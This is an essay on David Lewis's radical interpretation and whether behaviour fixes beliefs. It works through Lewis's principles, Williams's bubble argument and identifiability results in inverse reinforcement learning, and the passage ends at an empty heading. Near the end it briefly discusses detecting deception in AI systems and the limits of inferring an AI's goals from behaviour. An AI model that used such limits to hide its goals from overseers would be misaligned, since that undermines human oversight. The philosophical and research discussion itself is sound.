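# David Lewis's radical interpretation, and whether behavior alone fixes what a system believes

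## Lewis's problem: from the physical facts about Karl to his beliefs

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a creature believes, wants and means from facts described without mental or semantic words. Such facts might include that a man's arm rose, that light of a certain wavelength reached his eyes, and that he made a certain noise. They don't include that he waved, saw a friend or said hello, because describing him in those ways already assumes that he has a mind or a language. Philosophers have mostly used the task to ask what beliefs and meanings are. People consist of physical parts, and no physical description of those parts mentions beliefs. Yet people do have beliefs, and something about them must make that so.

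In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who must translate an unknown language by watching which sentences its speakers assent to, and when. In the early 1970s, Quine's student Donald Davidson extended the exercise by requiring the observer to work out the speaker's beliefs as well as the meanings of the words, and called it radical interpretation. David Lewis, an American philosopher at Princeton, then published a paper under the same title, *Radical Interpretation* (1974). According to *Lewis on Intentionality* (Stalnaker 2004), Lewis's paper began as a response to Davidson.

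Lewis calls the person under interpretation Karl, and sorts the facts about him into four bodies.

- P: everything about Karl as a physical system.
- Ao: Karl's attitudes, meaning his beliefs and desires, as we would put them in our language.
- Ak: the same attitudes, as Karl would put them in his own language.
- M: what the sentences of Karl's language mean, above all the conditions under which each is true.

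Given P, the problem is to solve for the other three. An interpreter could know either Ao or Ak without knowing the other, even though they seem to be the same thing. Suppose Karl's language is Pig Latin. An interpreter could know that Karl believes that snow is white without knowing that he would express this belief as "ownsnay isyay itewhay", and could know that Karl holds that sentence true without knowing what it means.

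For Lewis, beliefs come in degrees, and each attitude has a number and a time attached. For example, on Tuesday morning Karl might believe to degree 0.5 that it will rain. Desires also come in degrees, but their scale has no natural zero or unit, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The content of an attitude is what is believed or desired, in this case that it will rain.

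P covers a wide range of physical facts about Karl. It includes how he and each of his parts move, what light, sound and chemicals they take in and give off, and the masses and charges of his particles. It also includes his past, what causes what, and what would have happened had things gone differently. Lewis even allows rather abstract facts, such as that Karl has some inner states or other that stand in such-and-such causal relations to one another. P therefore includes the facts about Karl's brain and the pattern of causes and effects that runs through it. If Karl turned out to have an astral body, P would have to include the physics of that too.

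Lewis's question is "how do the facts determine these facts?", and the all-knowing interpreter who calculates Karl's beliefs from his particles is only a way of dramatizing it. Lewis warns against reading his account as an idealized handbook for anthropologists, and nobody has P or could have it. In chess, the moves so far and the rules together determine the position on the board. Lewis is looking for the equivalent of the rules. How a latecomer with a bad view might find out the position is a separate question, and one could answer it well without knowing the rules.

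In asking that question, Lewis assumes what he calls a minimal materialism, on which no two Karls could be exactly alike in P but differ in Ao, Ak or M. It is minimal because P may include any strange physics that exists, and because Lewis does not need to assume that facts about belief could be stated in the vocabulary of physics. If P leaves something about Karl's mind open, nothing else settles it, so his mind is indeterminate in that respect.

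Lewis finds the rules in what he calls our general theory of persons, the commonplaces that every competent adult accepts, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want and tend to believe what is in front of their eyes. He splits this theory into a definition and an empirical claim. By definition, something counts as Karl's system of beliefs, desires and meanings if and only if it more or less conforms to the theory. The empirical claim is that nearly every human being has such a system. Because everyone shares the concepts of belief and desire, Lewis wants the theory that defines them to be shared too, so he leaves out specialist science. A neuroscientist's finding that human beliefs always involve a certain sort of neural circuit might well be true, but adding it to the definition would change which concept is being defined.

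Karl is an ordinary human being. The empirical claim is about humans, and one of Lewis's examples of how Karl might differ from his interpreters is a taste for raw eel. The Martian in discussions of Lewis comes from a separate 1980 paper about pain.

### Behaviorism, functionalism and interpretationism

Behaviorists tried to get from physical facts to mental ones by treating statements about beliefs as statements about behavior. On their view, to say that Karl believes it is raining is to say that he does or would do things like take an umbrella or nod when someone asks whether it is wet out. But what a person does with a belief depends on what else is in his mind, so no behavior follows from the belief alone. If Karl loves getting soaked, he will leave the umbrella at home, and if he wants to deceive the questioner, he will shake his head.

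Functionalists answer that trouble by defining mental states together, each by its typical causes and effects, which include other mental states. Lewis had argued for a position of this kind in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), where a mental state is whatever state has the right causal role, meaning the right causal connections to sensory stimuli, bodily movements and other mental states. In a human being, this is presumably some state of the brain. The general theory of persons in the 1974 paper serves a similar purpose to the list of causal roles, since it defines belief, desire and meaning together by their relations to one another.

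Interpretationism, which Byrne calls interpretivism, is the view that to have certain beliefs and desires is to be correctly interpretable as having them. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne states the view using an Ideal Interpreter, a human being without lapses of attention and memory. On this version, Karl believes that it is raining if and only if such an interpreter, knowing the relevant facts but nothing yet about Karl's attitudes, would judge that he does. Byrne points out that this need not be behaviorism, because the interpreter may consider what goes on inside Karl. But Byrne reads Dennett and Davidson as holding that the interpreter does not need to look inside the subject's head.

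Lewis is an interpretationist in the broad sense but not in Byrne's stricter sense, which requires the interpreter's judgment to be an indispensable part of the account. Lewis's account can omit the knower and keep only the constraints. Byrne cites the passage about facts determining facts as his reason for not counting Lewis as an interpretationist.

### Where Davidson and Dennett begin

Davidson starts from a speaker's attitude to sentences. Suppose a man repeatedly says "Es regnet" when it is raining near him. On Davidson's view, an observer may take him to hold the sentence true. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that holding a sentence true is, in Davidson's phrase, a "vector of two forces": what the sentence means and what the speaker believes. Someone who knew either could work out the other, but the observer knows neither.

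Davidson breaks the circle with a principle of charity. The observer assumes that the speaker reasons more or less logically and, in simple cases, believes what the observer would believe in his place. Since it is raining, the speaker presumably believes that it is raining, so "Es regnet" is presumably true if and only if it is raining. One such guess is weak evidence, so the observer tests it against further utterances, corrects the assignment of meanings, and uses the improved meanings to correct the assignment of beliefs. The observer repeats this process until the two assignments settle into what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes as some sort of equilibrium.

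Lewis begins further back than Davidson. Holding a sentence true is already a mental attitude, so it cannot appear in P, the physical facts about Karl. Byrne thinks Davidson should have begun further back too, since Davidson seems convinced that an observer can recover what people think from their movements and sounds.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett begins his account of belief with almost no appeal to language. *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance applies the laws of physics to its parts. The design stance, which we might take toward an alarm clock, predicts that it will do what its makers built it to do. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. From this stance, we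 might predict that a chess computer will not take a knight because it sees that it would lose a rook. For Dennett, all there is to being a believer is being a system much of whose behavior this strategy reliably predicts, and to have a particular belief is for the most predictive interpretation to include it.

One objection is that this would count everything as a believer. Dennett raises it with a lectern, which we could credit with believing that it stands at the center of the civilized world and wanting to stay there. That would explain why it doesn't move. Dennett replies that attributing these beliefs gives us no new predictions, since we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the beliefs to match. Robert Nozick raised a different objection. He suggested imagining beings so good at physics that they could predict every human movement from the particles, without thinking of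 anyone as believing anything, and this raises the question of whether humans would be believers from their point of view. Dennett says these beings would still be missing something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors by countless different finger movements and sounds, all with the same effect on the market, and someone who tracked only the particles would not see what those movements have in common.

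Those imaginary physicists are in much the same position as Lewis's knower. They have something like P, and Dennett claims that it contains a pattern of beliefs and desires that they could find. Dennett and Lewis disagree about what makes an interpretation right. Dennett thinks it is success in prediction, and Lewis thinks it is conformity to the theory that defines belief and desire.

Dennett also considers a system's internal structure. On his account, a thermostat has something like a belief that the room is too cold, but if the same device were wired to a water tank, the "belief" would be about water. If it were given eyes, ears, some geography, and the job of buying its own fuel, it would work in fewer and fewer alternative settings, and its internal structure would grow along with its versatility. Dennett therefore holds that testing for belief by prediction, though it looks shallow,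 severely constrains how a genuine believer is built. How severe the constraint is matters to anyone who hopes to infer beliefs from behavior.

### Lewis's six principles

Lewis offers six principles as constraints on the solution, and admits that some may be redundant and that the list may be incomplete. Two of them, Charity and Rationalization, constrain the solution most.

Under the Principle of Charity, the interpreter should represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire, by the interpreter's own standards. Lewis is unembarrassed about this, since the alternative is to go by standards one does not accept. In a crude version of the principle, the interpreter gives Karl the interpreter's own opinions wherever possible. Lewis thinks that is uncharitable. Suppose Karl grew up in a valley where every red mushroom was good to eat, and has never heard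 of a poisonous one. An interpreter who knows that some red mushrooms are poisonous should not attribute that knowledge to Karl. Karl has had no reason to doubt red mushrooms, and the interpreter, with Karl's history, would have trusted them too.

The improved version builds this in. There must be one inductive method, meaning a way of getting from evidence to beliefs, and one set of basic values, such that roughly:

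- the method turns our evidence into our beliefs,
- the same method turns Karl's evidence into Karl's beliefs,
- the values together with our beliefs yield our desires,
- the same values together with Karl's beliefs yield Karl's desires.

The interpreter learns Karl's evidence from P, which describes in physical terms what has reached Karl's senses over his life. In the mushroom case, Karl and the interpreter generalize from experience in the same way and both like a good meal. Their different histories explain why they have different beliefs about red mushrooms, and so why one wants the mushrooms and the other avoids them.

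Lewis insists on "roughly" in this version of the principle because upbringing affects more than a person's evidence. Karl may never have learned to beware of hasty generalization, and he may have learned to like raw eel. Common sense has no exact theory of such effects, so Lewis sets them aside as an idealization and asks us not to apply the principle too strictly. The principle is also very weak if taken literally. A "method" that produced our beliefs from our evidence and any nonsense from Karl's would satisfy it. "Inductive method" must therefore mean something that deserves to count as reasoning, and much of the principle's force depends on this requirement.

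According to the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for his raw behavior, meaning the movements of his body, described physically. A description of his raw behavior can include the paths his fingers follow and the forces they exert, but not that he signs a check, because signing involves an intention, and intentions are among the things to solve for.

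Lewis spells out "good reasons" with decision theory, the mathematical account of rational choice. Each action open to Karl at a given moment has an expected utility, which is the average value to him of its possible outcomes, weighted by how strongly he believes each would come about. The action he takes should have the highest expected utility, or tie for it.

For example, suppose Karl is standing by the door, next to an umbrella, and an interpretation gives him a degree of belief of 0.5 that it will rain. It also assigns him a value of 0 for getting wet, 10 for a dry walk with free hands, and 6 for a walk with the umbrella whatever the weather.

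| What Karl's body does | If it rains (0.5) | If it stays dry (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| His hand lifts the umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| His hand stays at his side | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If Karl reaches for the umbrella, this interpretation makes sense of it. If it had put his belief in rain at 0.3, leaving the umbrella would have scored 7 against 6 for taking it, and reaching for it would have looked irrational. The two options score the same when the belief is 0.4. The zero and unit of desire are arbitrary, so doubling every value and adding 5 doesn't change which option scores higher. Taking the umbrella then scores 17 and leaving it scores 15, so Karl still takes it.

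The example also shows why Rationalization alone cannot determine Karl's beliefs. If his degree of belief in rain stays at 0.3 but he hardly minds carrying things, so that taking the umbrella is worth 8, then taking it beats leaving it by 8 to 7. The same movement is rational for a different reason. But if P records that Karl has just stood under a black sky listening to thunder, Charity makes a degree of belief of 0.3 hard to defend.

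Lewis holds that decision theory only sets out, in an orderly way, the consequences of some well-chosen commonplaces about belief, preference and choice. He therefore doesn't count it as the kind of specialist science he wanted to keep out, though its notation may look strange to an outsider.

The other four principles concern language. Truthfulness links Karl's attitudes to his meanings. Lewis regards a language as a convention among its speakers, and Karl should have the attitudes that make up his share of that convention. If M assigns "Ionlay!" the condition that a lion is present, then Karl should want to utter "Ionlay!" only if a lion is present, should come to believe that one is present when he hears others utter it, and should believe that the others are like him in both respects. He should also believe that they expect this of him, or at least that they do not expect the contrary,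 and so on for higher-order expectations.

Generativity applies only to M. A language has no longest sentence, so an endless list pairing each sentence with its truth condition would not describe what a finite speaker has mastered. M should follow from a finite set of rules, preferably simple and uniform ones. An M on which "ownsnay" stood for snow in short sentences and for coal in sentences of more than twenty words would do badly by this standard, even if it had finitely many rules.

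According to the Manifestation Principle, Karl's beliefs, as he would express them, should normally show in what he could be brought to say. If he believes that there is a lion about, then in suitable circumstances he should say "Ionlay!" The exceptions are cases in which Karl has a special reason to deceive others or keep his belief secret, for example because he wants to hunt the lion alone. Lewis suspects that desires need a similar principle but admits that he does not see how to state it.

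According to the Triangle Principle, Karl's attitudes should be the same whichever language one expresses them in. If "ownsnay isyay itewhay" has the same truth condition in Karl's language as "snow is white" has in English, and Ak specifies that Karl believes the Pig Latin sentence to degree 0.95, then Ao must specify that he believes to degree 0.95 that snow is white.

### Attitudes first, then words

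Lewis compares ways of applying these principles. In the method he builds from Davidson's work, roughly, the interpreter first uses Charity to fill in Karl's beliefs provisionally. The interpreter uses these beliefs to set aside the occasions on which Karl might be lying, and infers from his speech which of his own sentences he believes. The interpreter then solves for Karl's meanings and beliefs together, trading Charity off against the simplicity of the grammar. Only then does the interpreter use the rest of Karl's behavior to work out his desires, starting again if the results conflict with the earlier steps.

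Lewis doubts that Davidson's method is adequate, mostly because it makes no use of Truthfulness. It treats Karl's speech as an expression of his beliefs and neglects it as a practice he shares with other people. It also uses Rationalization to fix Karl's desires but not his beliefs, and so ignores much of what his conduct shows about what he thinks. Lewis suspects that Davidson's central step, finding beliefs and meanings together from sentences held true, may be badly indeterminate by itself, even if the whole problem is not.

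One of Davidson's examples, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, makes the suspicion concrete. A woman calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green by "blue" and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong about them. Davidson thinks nothing in the world decides between these two readings. But suppose that whenever she wants a matching set of stones, she silently puts emeralds with grass-colored stones and keeps them apart from sky-colored ones. Under Lewis's approach, her sorting is a reason to credit her with believing that emeralds are green before anyone has asked what she means by "blue". Such evidence may not settle every case like this, but it plays no part in the step at which Davidson's interpreter must choose between the readings.

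Lewis's preferred order is nearly the reverse of the one taken from Davidson. The interpreter first works out all of Karl's attitudes as expressed in our language, Ao, from the physical facts, P, using Charity and Rationalization and treating Karl's talk as more behavior to explain. The interpreter then assigns his meanings, M, so that the attitudes already found amount to a convention of truthfulness, with Generativity keeping the meanings orderly. Karl's attitudes in his own words, Ak, follow by the Triangle Principle, and Manifestation should then be satisfied automatically. This order reflects Lewis's view that words mean what they do because of what their users think and want, whereas Davidson takes belief and meaning to be so interdependent that neither comes first. Stalnaker notes that Lewis still preferred to start with the attitudes a decade later, when replying to a problem that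 Hilary Putnam had posed about language.

Lewis does not press the point hard. If no part of the problem can be solved separately, the all-knowing interpreter, who has unlimited patience, can still try every complete solution in turn and keep those that satisfy all six principles. The choice of order therefore affects only how the determination looks when taken in stages.

In Lewis's preferred order, the step that yields Karl's beliefs and desires draws on P for only two things, Karl's behavior and the history of his evidence. Charity concerns what has reached his senses, and Rationalization concerns how his body moves. P also includes the state of every neuron, but the interpreter never uses that information. The four principles about language do not change this, since they bring in only Karl's speech and the attitudes behind it. This is surprising from a philosopher who had defined mental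 states two years earlier by their causal roles, including their connections to other inner states. Lewis later judged the 1974 paper too behaviorist. In the 1983 *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, he also regretted posing the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", as if nobody but Karl mattered to it.

### How much the principles settle

The principles don't guarantee a single solution. Lewis distinguishes three ways there might be several, and thinks only one of them would be alarming.

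The mildest kind of indeterminacy affects the parts of sentences. In Quine's best-known example, speakers of an unknown language use the word "gavagai" when rabbits run by. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an attached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. A translator can take the word to be true of any of these by adjusting the rest of the grammar, and whole sentences will still be true in the same circumstances. Lewis accepts this, at least if Generativity is the only constraint on how we divide sentences up.

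The indeterminacy of compromise, as Lewis calls it, is more troublesome. Real people do not fit the theory of persons perfectly, and there can be several imperfect ways to fit it to them. Lewis's example is the confused desires of a compulsive thief. An interpreter might credit him with a strong desire for the things he steals, which explains the theft but poorly explains why he throws them away. Another might credit him with a desire to be honest, which explains his remorse but not the theft. Perhaps neither account is better. Dennett similarly thinks that when people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what they believe.

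The remaining case is one in which two solutions satisfy every constraint perfectly but disagree about what Karl believes, what he wants, or when his sentences are true. Dennett would accept such a tie as an objective fact about Karl, important in principle but negligible in practice for anything as complicated as a human being. Davidson compares rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, which record the same facts in different ways. Lewis refuses to accept that such a case is possible. He says that no convincing example exists and that no proof could establish one, because anyone who produced two perfect but conflicting solutions "will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints".

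Lewis calls this a credo, and it is more a commitment than an argument. It makes the position hard to refute, since any counterexample becomes a reason to look for a seventh principle. Still, the six principles are Lewis's attempt to write down what everyone already knows about persons, and he concedes that the list may have gaps. It is more reasonable to suppose that such a list is incomplete than that there is no fact about what an ordinary man with a full set of opinions believes.

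Lewis's refusal covers only perfect solutions, however. If no real person fits the theory perfectly, two good but imperfect interpretations of Karl could differ a great deal without violating Lewis's credo. The credo is also open to challenge from anyone who can construct the two perfect solutions it rules out. Charity and Rationalization depend only on Karl's evidence and behavior, so the natural way to try is to look for two very different sets of beliefs and desires that fit both equally well.

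## Why fit with evidence and behavior leaves beliefs open

Lewis himself found such a pair in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). There he assumes more than he did in 1974, supposing that we already know the subject's inner states, which are most likely brain states, and the causal role of each. We still have to assign contents to these states, for example by deciding that one is a belief that it is raining and another is a desire for soup.

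Lewis's main constraints on this assignment are principles of fit, which match contents to causal roles. If round things in front of the eyes typically cause a certain state, that state is a good candidate for the visual experience of something round. A state that counts as the intention to raise a hand should normally make the hand rise. If we credit Karl with beliefs and desires that make raising his hand a good way to get what he wants, those beliefs and desires should typically cause that intention. Lewis argues that these principles still allow "preposterous and perverse misinterpretations", because a mistake about Karl's beliefs can cancel out a mistake about his desires.

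### C, V and fit

To prove the point, Lewis simplifies an interpretation to a pair of functions, C and V, over possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way everything could be, including what Karl never sees. C gives each world a probability, and V scores how desirable it is.

C represents Karl's opinions before any evidence comes in. When he receives evidence E, he conditionalizes, setting the probability of every world where E is false to zero and scaling up the others in proportion until they add up to 1. If the worlds where E is true had a total probability of 0.5, each one's probability doubles. V doesn't change, because a world is already complete in every detail, so evidence can change how likely it is but not how good it would be.

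The value of an action B after evidence E is the average of V over the worlds in which E is true and Karl does B, weighted by C:

value of B after E = (sum of C × V over those worlds) ÷ (sum of C over those worlds)

C and V rationalize behavior B after evidence E if no alternative action has a higher value. They fit Karl if any evidence E he might receive would put him into a state that causes behavior that C and V rationalize after E. So fit depends on what Karl would do given any evidence he might receive, as well as on what he has actually done.

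### Swapping equivalent worlds

Lewis calls two worlds equivalent if they are alike in the subject's evidence and behavior, even if they differ in every other way. He notes that a perfectly decent world is equivalent to worlds where everything the subject doesn't observe is horrendously nasty, and to counterinductive worlds, where the unobserved parts break every pattern that the observed parts follow.

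Equivalent worlds agree on whether E is true and on whether Karl does B. So when we calculate the value of B after E, we include either every world in an equivalence class or none of them. We need only two numbers from each class we include, the total of C and the C-weighted average of V. Exchanging the C and V values of two equivalent worlds changes neither number, so the new interpretation fits exactly as well as the first.

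For example, suppose Karl is deciding whether to open a box, and only four worlds matter. He opens the box in two of them. His experiences and movements are the same in both, but one world is normal throughout, while the other is horrible in the parts he never sees. The two worlds where he leaves the box shut differ from each other in the same way.

| World | C | V | C after swap | V after swap |
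|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box opened, unseen parts normal | 0.4 | 10 | 0.1 | −20 |
| Box opened, unseen parts horrible | 0.1 | −20 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Box shut, unseen parts normal | 0.4 | 5 | 0.1 | −10 |
| Box shut, unseen parts horrible | 0.1 | −10 | 0.4 | 5 |

Before the swap, the worlds where Karl opens the box have a total C of 0.5 and an average V of (0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × −20) ÷ 0.5 = 4. The worlds where he leaves it shut also have a total C of 0.5, and their average V is (0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × −10) ÷ 0.5 = 2. So he opens the box. After the swap, the same products appear in a different order, so the averages are still 4 and 2 and he still opens it. But he used to give a probability of 0.2 to the unseen parts of the world being horrible, and dreaded it, whereas he now gives it 0.8 and prefers it that way.

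Further evidence doesn't help us choose between the two interpretations. When Karl sees the open lid, he rules out the worlds where the box stays shut, and his credences in the other two double, to 0.8 and 0.2. The average V is still 4 on either interpretation. Asking Karl what he thinks doesn't help either, because his answer is also behavior. If C and V make it rational for him to say that the world is a decent place, so does the swapped pair.

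The swap doesn't change what experiences Karl expects, because each class keeps its total probability and settles everything he will ever see or do. But it changes his opinions about everything else, including things that may be close to him, such as what is at the back of a cupboard in a world where he never looks there.

### What knowing the causal roles adds

This result holds even if the interpreter knows more than Karl's outward behavior, because Lewis states the problem for states whose causal roles the interpreter already knows. A perfect scan that recorded every state of Karl's brain, with all its causes and effects, would give the interpreter only information that the argument already assumes.

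In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) shows that the principle of fit, written out in full, constrains how Karl's inner states relate to each other as well as how he behaves. First, whatever evidence Karl receives, he should end up in a state that makes him do what his updated beliefs and his desires recommend. Second, if a state with beliefs C and desires V leads to another state when he receives evidence E, the new state must have C updated on E as its beliefs and the same desires V. This second requirement rules out interpretations that assign sensible contents at each moment but change them arbitrarily from one moment to the next. It doesn't rule out the swapped interpretation, because updating multiplies the probabilities of equivalent worlds by the same number, so swapping and then updating gives the same result as updating and then swapping. Anyone who thinks that a closer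 look at Karl's brain would settle what he believes needs a further principle that connects brain states to contents.

Lewis admits his simplifications were "dire". He left out, among other things, intentions, changes in basic values, and the limits of people's logical ability. He conjectures, without proof, that an account that included them would still allow perverse interpretations.

### The bubble puzzle

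*Representational Scepticism* (Williams 2016) develops the argument in detail through the example of Karl, who sees a pile of banknotes out of reach on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end so that the notes will fly up and he can catch them. The obvious explanation is that he thinks he lives in a normal world and would rather be rich than poor in it. Another is that he is confident that things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and would rather be rich than poor in a world like that. Both sets of beliefs and desires give him a good reason to hit the seesaw.

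Williams defines Karl's bubble as the part of the world that is enough to fix what evidence he receives and what he does. For any world, there is another that contains only an exact duplicate of his bubble. Karl's evidence and actions don't distinguish the two, so they belong to the same class. Williams proves that interpretations that agree on the probability and average value of every class recommend the same choices after any evidence. Swapping two worlds is therefore only one way to get a strange interpretation. One could also give all of a class's probability to its bubble world, divide it equally among the class's members, or assign no probabilities to individual worlds. The result still holds if evidence raises Karl's confidence in something to 0.9, say, instead of making him certain.

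If fit with evidence and behavior were the only constraint, nothing would determine that Karl has thoughts about distant stars rather than thoughts that his surroundings are just as if there were stars. Williams calls this representational skepticism.

How much is in doubt depends on what counts as evidence and action. If Karl's evidence consists only of patterns of sensation and his actions are just acts of will, the bubble barely extends beyond his own mind. If looking at the night sky gives him evidence about the stars themselves, the bubble is enormous, but it still ends somewhere. The puzzle arises even though Williams starts with more information than Lewis allowed in 1974, describing Karl's evidence and choices in ordinary mental terms.

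Williams found a flaw in the argument as Lewis gave it. My calculation for the box example, like Lewis's, used the value of an action given that Karl performs it.

Lewis preferred causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would bring about. Karl can't affect whether distant parts of the world are horrible, so the theory treats this as part of a fixed background. We weight each possible background by how probable Karl thinks it is, and the weights are the same whatever he does. In the original box example, the normal background has probability 0.8 and the horrible one 0.2. Opening the box is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × −20 = 4 and leaving it shut is worth 2, as before.

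Now suppose we swap only the two worlds in which Karl opens the box. Under the earlier method, nothing changes. Under the causal method, each background now has a probability of 0.5, so opening the box is worth 0.5 × −20 + 0.5 × 10 = −5, and leaving it shut is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × −10 = −2.5. Karl should leave it shut, so the interpretation no longer fits a man who opens it. In Williams's own example, a swap of this kind changes the value of an action from 7.8 to −45.

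Williams also repairs the argument by exchanging entire backgrounds, along with everything Karl might do in them. The table shows an exchange of this kind, with both pairs of worlds swapped at once, and opening still wins by 4 to 2 on the causal theory. Lewis's conclusion therefore still holds under his own theory of choice, although the simple exchange of any two equivalent worlds no longer works.

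### Inferring rewards from behavior

Machine-learning researchers met a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to build systems that learn what people want by watching them. The observer starts from a policy, a rule for what the agent does in each situation, and tries to recover the reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how much the agent wants it. Researchers already knew that different reward functions can lead to the same policy. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) identified a worse form of the problem, which arises because people aren't fully rational.

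Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns what the person wants into actions and includes their biases and mistakes. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, since a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward function is. So unless we assume something about the planner, we can't learn anything about what a person wants from their behavior.

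One might hope to get around this by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann test the idea with three degenerate explanations, which would apply to Karl as follows:

- He wants nothing, and his planner produces his actual behavior regardless.
- In every situation he wants to do exactly what he does, and he always takes the action he wants most.
- In every situation he wants to avoid exactly what he does, and he always takes the action he wants least.

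A pair of planner and reward function counts as simpler if a shorter computer program can write it out. Any correct pair determines the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three degenerate pairs can be built from the policy in a few short steps, so all three are about as simple as a correct pair can be. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, in which those steps are short to write.

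Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation of a person is more complicated than these. For instance, people shown an irrelevant number will change what they are willing to pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants and biases would have to include many such details. Another of their results doesn't depend on this argument. If we reverse every desire in the sensible explanation, and also reverse the planner so that it does its best to frustrate those desires, the behavior is the same and the explanation is about equally simple. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to decide whether Karl loves his children or hates them and is bad at harming them.

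Lewis's requirement that Karl's actions be rational excludes the third degenerate explanation and the reversed one. It doesn't exclude the first, because all actions are equally good to a man who wants nothing, so none is irrational. Nor does it exclude the second, because a man who wants above all to do exactly what he does always acts rationally.

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning rules out planners like these by assuming that the agent is roughly rational and takes better actions more often. But the second explanation reappears under this assumption. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that we can always set the reward for an action to the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. If Karl opens the box nine times in ten, opening it gets a reward of about −0.1 and leaving it shut gets about −2.3. These rewards reproduce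 his behavior exactly, whatever he really wants. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalizes the point: any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability can be explained by some reward function, but that function need not be the agent's own.

Suppose we also know exactly what the agent believes about the effects of its actions and how much it discounts the future. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out what behavior then reveals. Two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by a term of the form

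Φ(s) − β × (expected Φ of the next situation)

where s is the present situation, β is the discount factor, and Φ is any function that gives each situation a number. Kang adds that this holds "regardless of how rich the data is".

For example, Karl is in the hall and can go into the kitchen or leave the house. He values a reward on the next step at 0.9 of the same reward now. Let Φ be 10 for the kitchen and 0 everywhere else. The new reward function subtracts 9 for going into the kitchen and adds 10 once he is there. From the hall, that 10 is worth 9, so the two changes cancel and he behaves as before. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to very general sets of situations and actions. It also lets rewards vary freely for combinations of situation and action that never arise under the agent's policy.

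One way to remove this uncertainty is to know the reward for one action in every situation, which Kang calls an anchor action. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the researcher supplies its cost. How often the agent picks each action then shows how much better or worse that action is than the anchor, which determines the other rewards. Kang calls this a normalization, not a restriction on what the agent could want. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous" because a model with the wrong anchor reward can fit past behavior perfectly and still give wrong predictions when circumstances change.

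The kitchen example supports Rawat and Rust. The original and altered rewards both fit everything Karl did until the door began to stick, but they then recommend different actions. Suppose a meal in the kitchen is worth 4 to him as seen from the hall, and the door now opens only half the time. With the original rewards, trying the door is worth 2, so he should try it. With the altered rewards, he still loses 9 by trying, but the gain of 10 comes only half the time and is worth 4.5, so trying is worth 2 − 9 + 4.5 = −2.5 and he should leave.

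### Would richer behavioral data be enough?

Watching Karl for longer, or in more varied conditions, would not settle what he believes, because fit in Lewis's argument already covers what Karl would do after any possible evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise assume that the observer knows the person's policy completely and could predict every action.

New kinds of choices might fix beliefs better. Representation theorems show that if a rational agent's preferences cover a rich enough range of options, they fix the agent's degrees of belief and, up to a choice of scale, its desires. Williams replies that these theorems rely on options that no ordinary person has. Karl can't choose whether a fly near Alpha Centauri drops dead. Even if God offered to bring about whatever Karl picked, Karl would have to indicate his choice by nodding or speaking inside his bubble.

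Varied environments do help us identify an agent's rewards. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 theorem by Cao and colleagues that behavior in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics fixes the rewards up to a constant. If we watch Karl before and after the kitchen door starts to stick, we can rule out the altered rewards. But the theorem assumes that we know how the agent turns rewards into choices, and that the agent's beliefs about each environment are correct. If Karl hasn't noticed that the door sticks, he will act as he did before, and we will draw the wrong conclusion about what he wants. Varied environments also don't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation, because a planner that frustrates reversed desires does so in every environment.

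When inference from behavior works, the observer already knows one of the things Lewis wanted to solve for. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that recovered the servers' beliefs about how likely each kind of serve was to win. The researchers could do this because they assumed that servers want to win and restricted the form the beliefs could take. *General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly proves that an artificial agent's policy and goal together reveal its model of the world. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the goal from the policy and a model of the world.

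*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares an AI system with a dog near unattended food. We can safely assume that the dog wants the food, so its movements are good evidence of what it believes. If we are unsure about both the goals and the beliefs of an AI system, its actions leave them "very underdetermined" unless an experiment can separate the two. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on some model of the world and derive bounds on how it might behave in environments where nobody has observed it. These bounds limit what anyone could predict from its past behavior alone.

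Yet people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. Lewis had proposed something similar in 1983. He thought that an interpretation must also satisfy principles of humanity, which build on the Principle of Charity from 1974. These principles count against interpreting Karl as liking horrors he will never see. They also favor contents that involve natural properties, such as being green, and Lewis thought the principles would not work without this preference.

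## Natural properties and eligible contents

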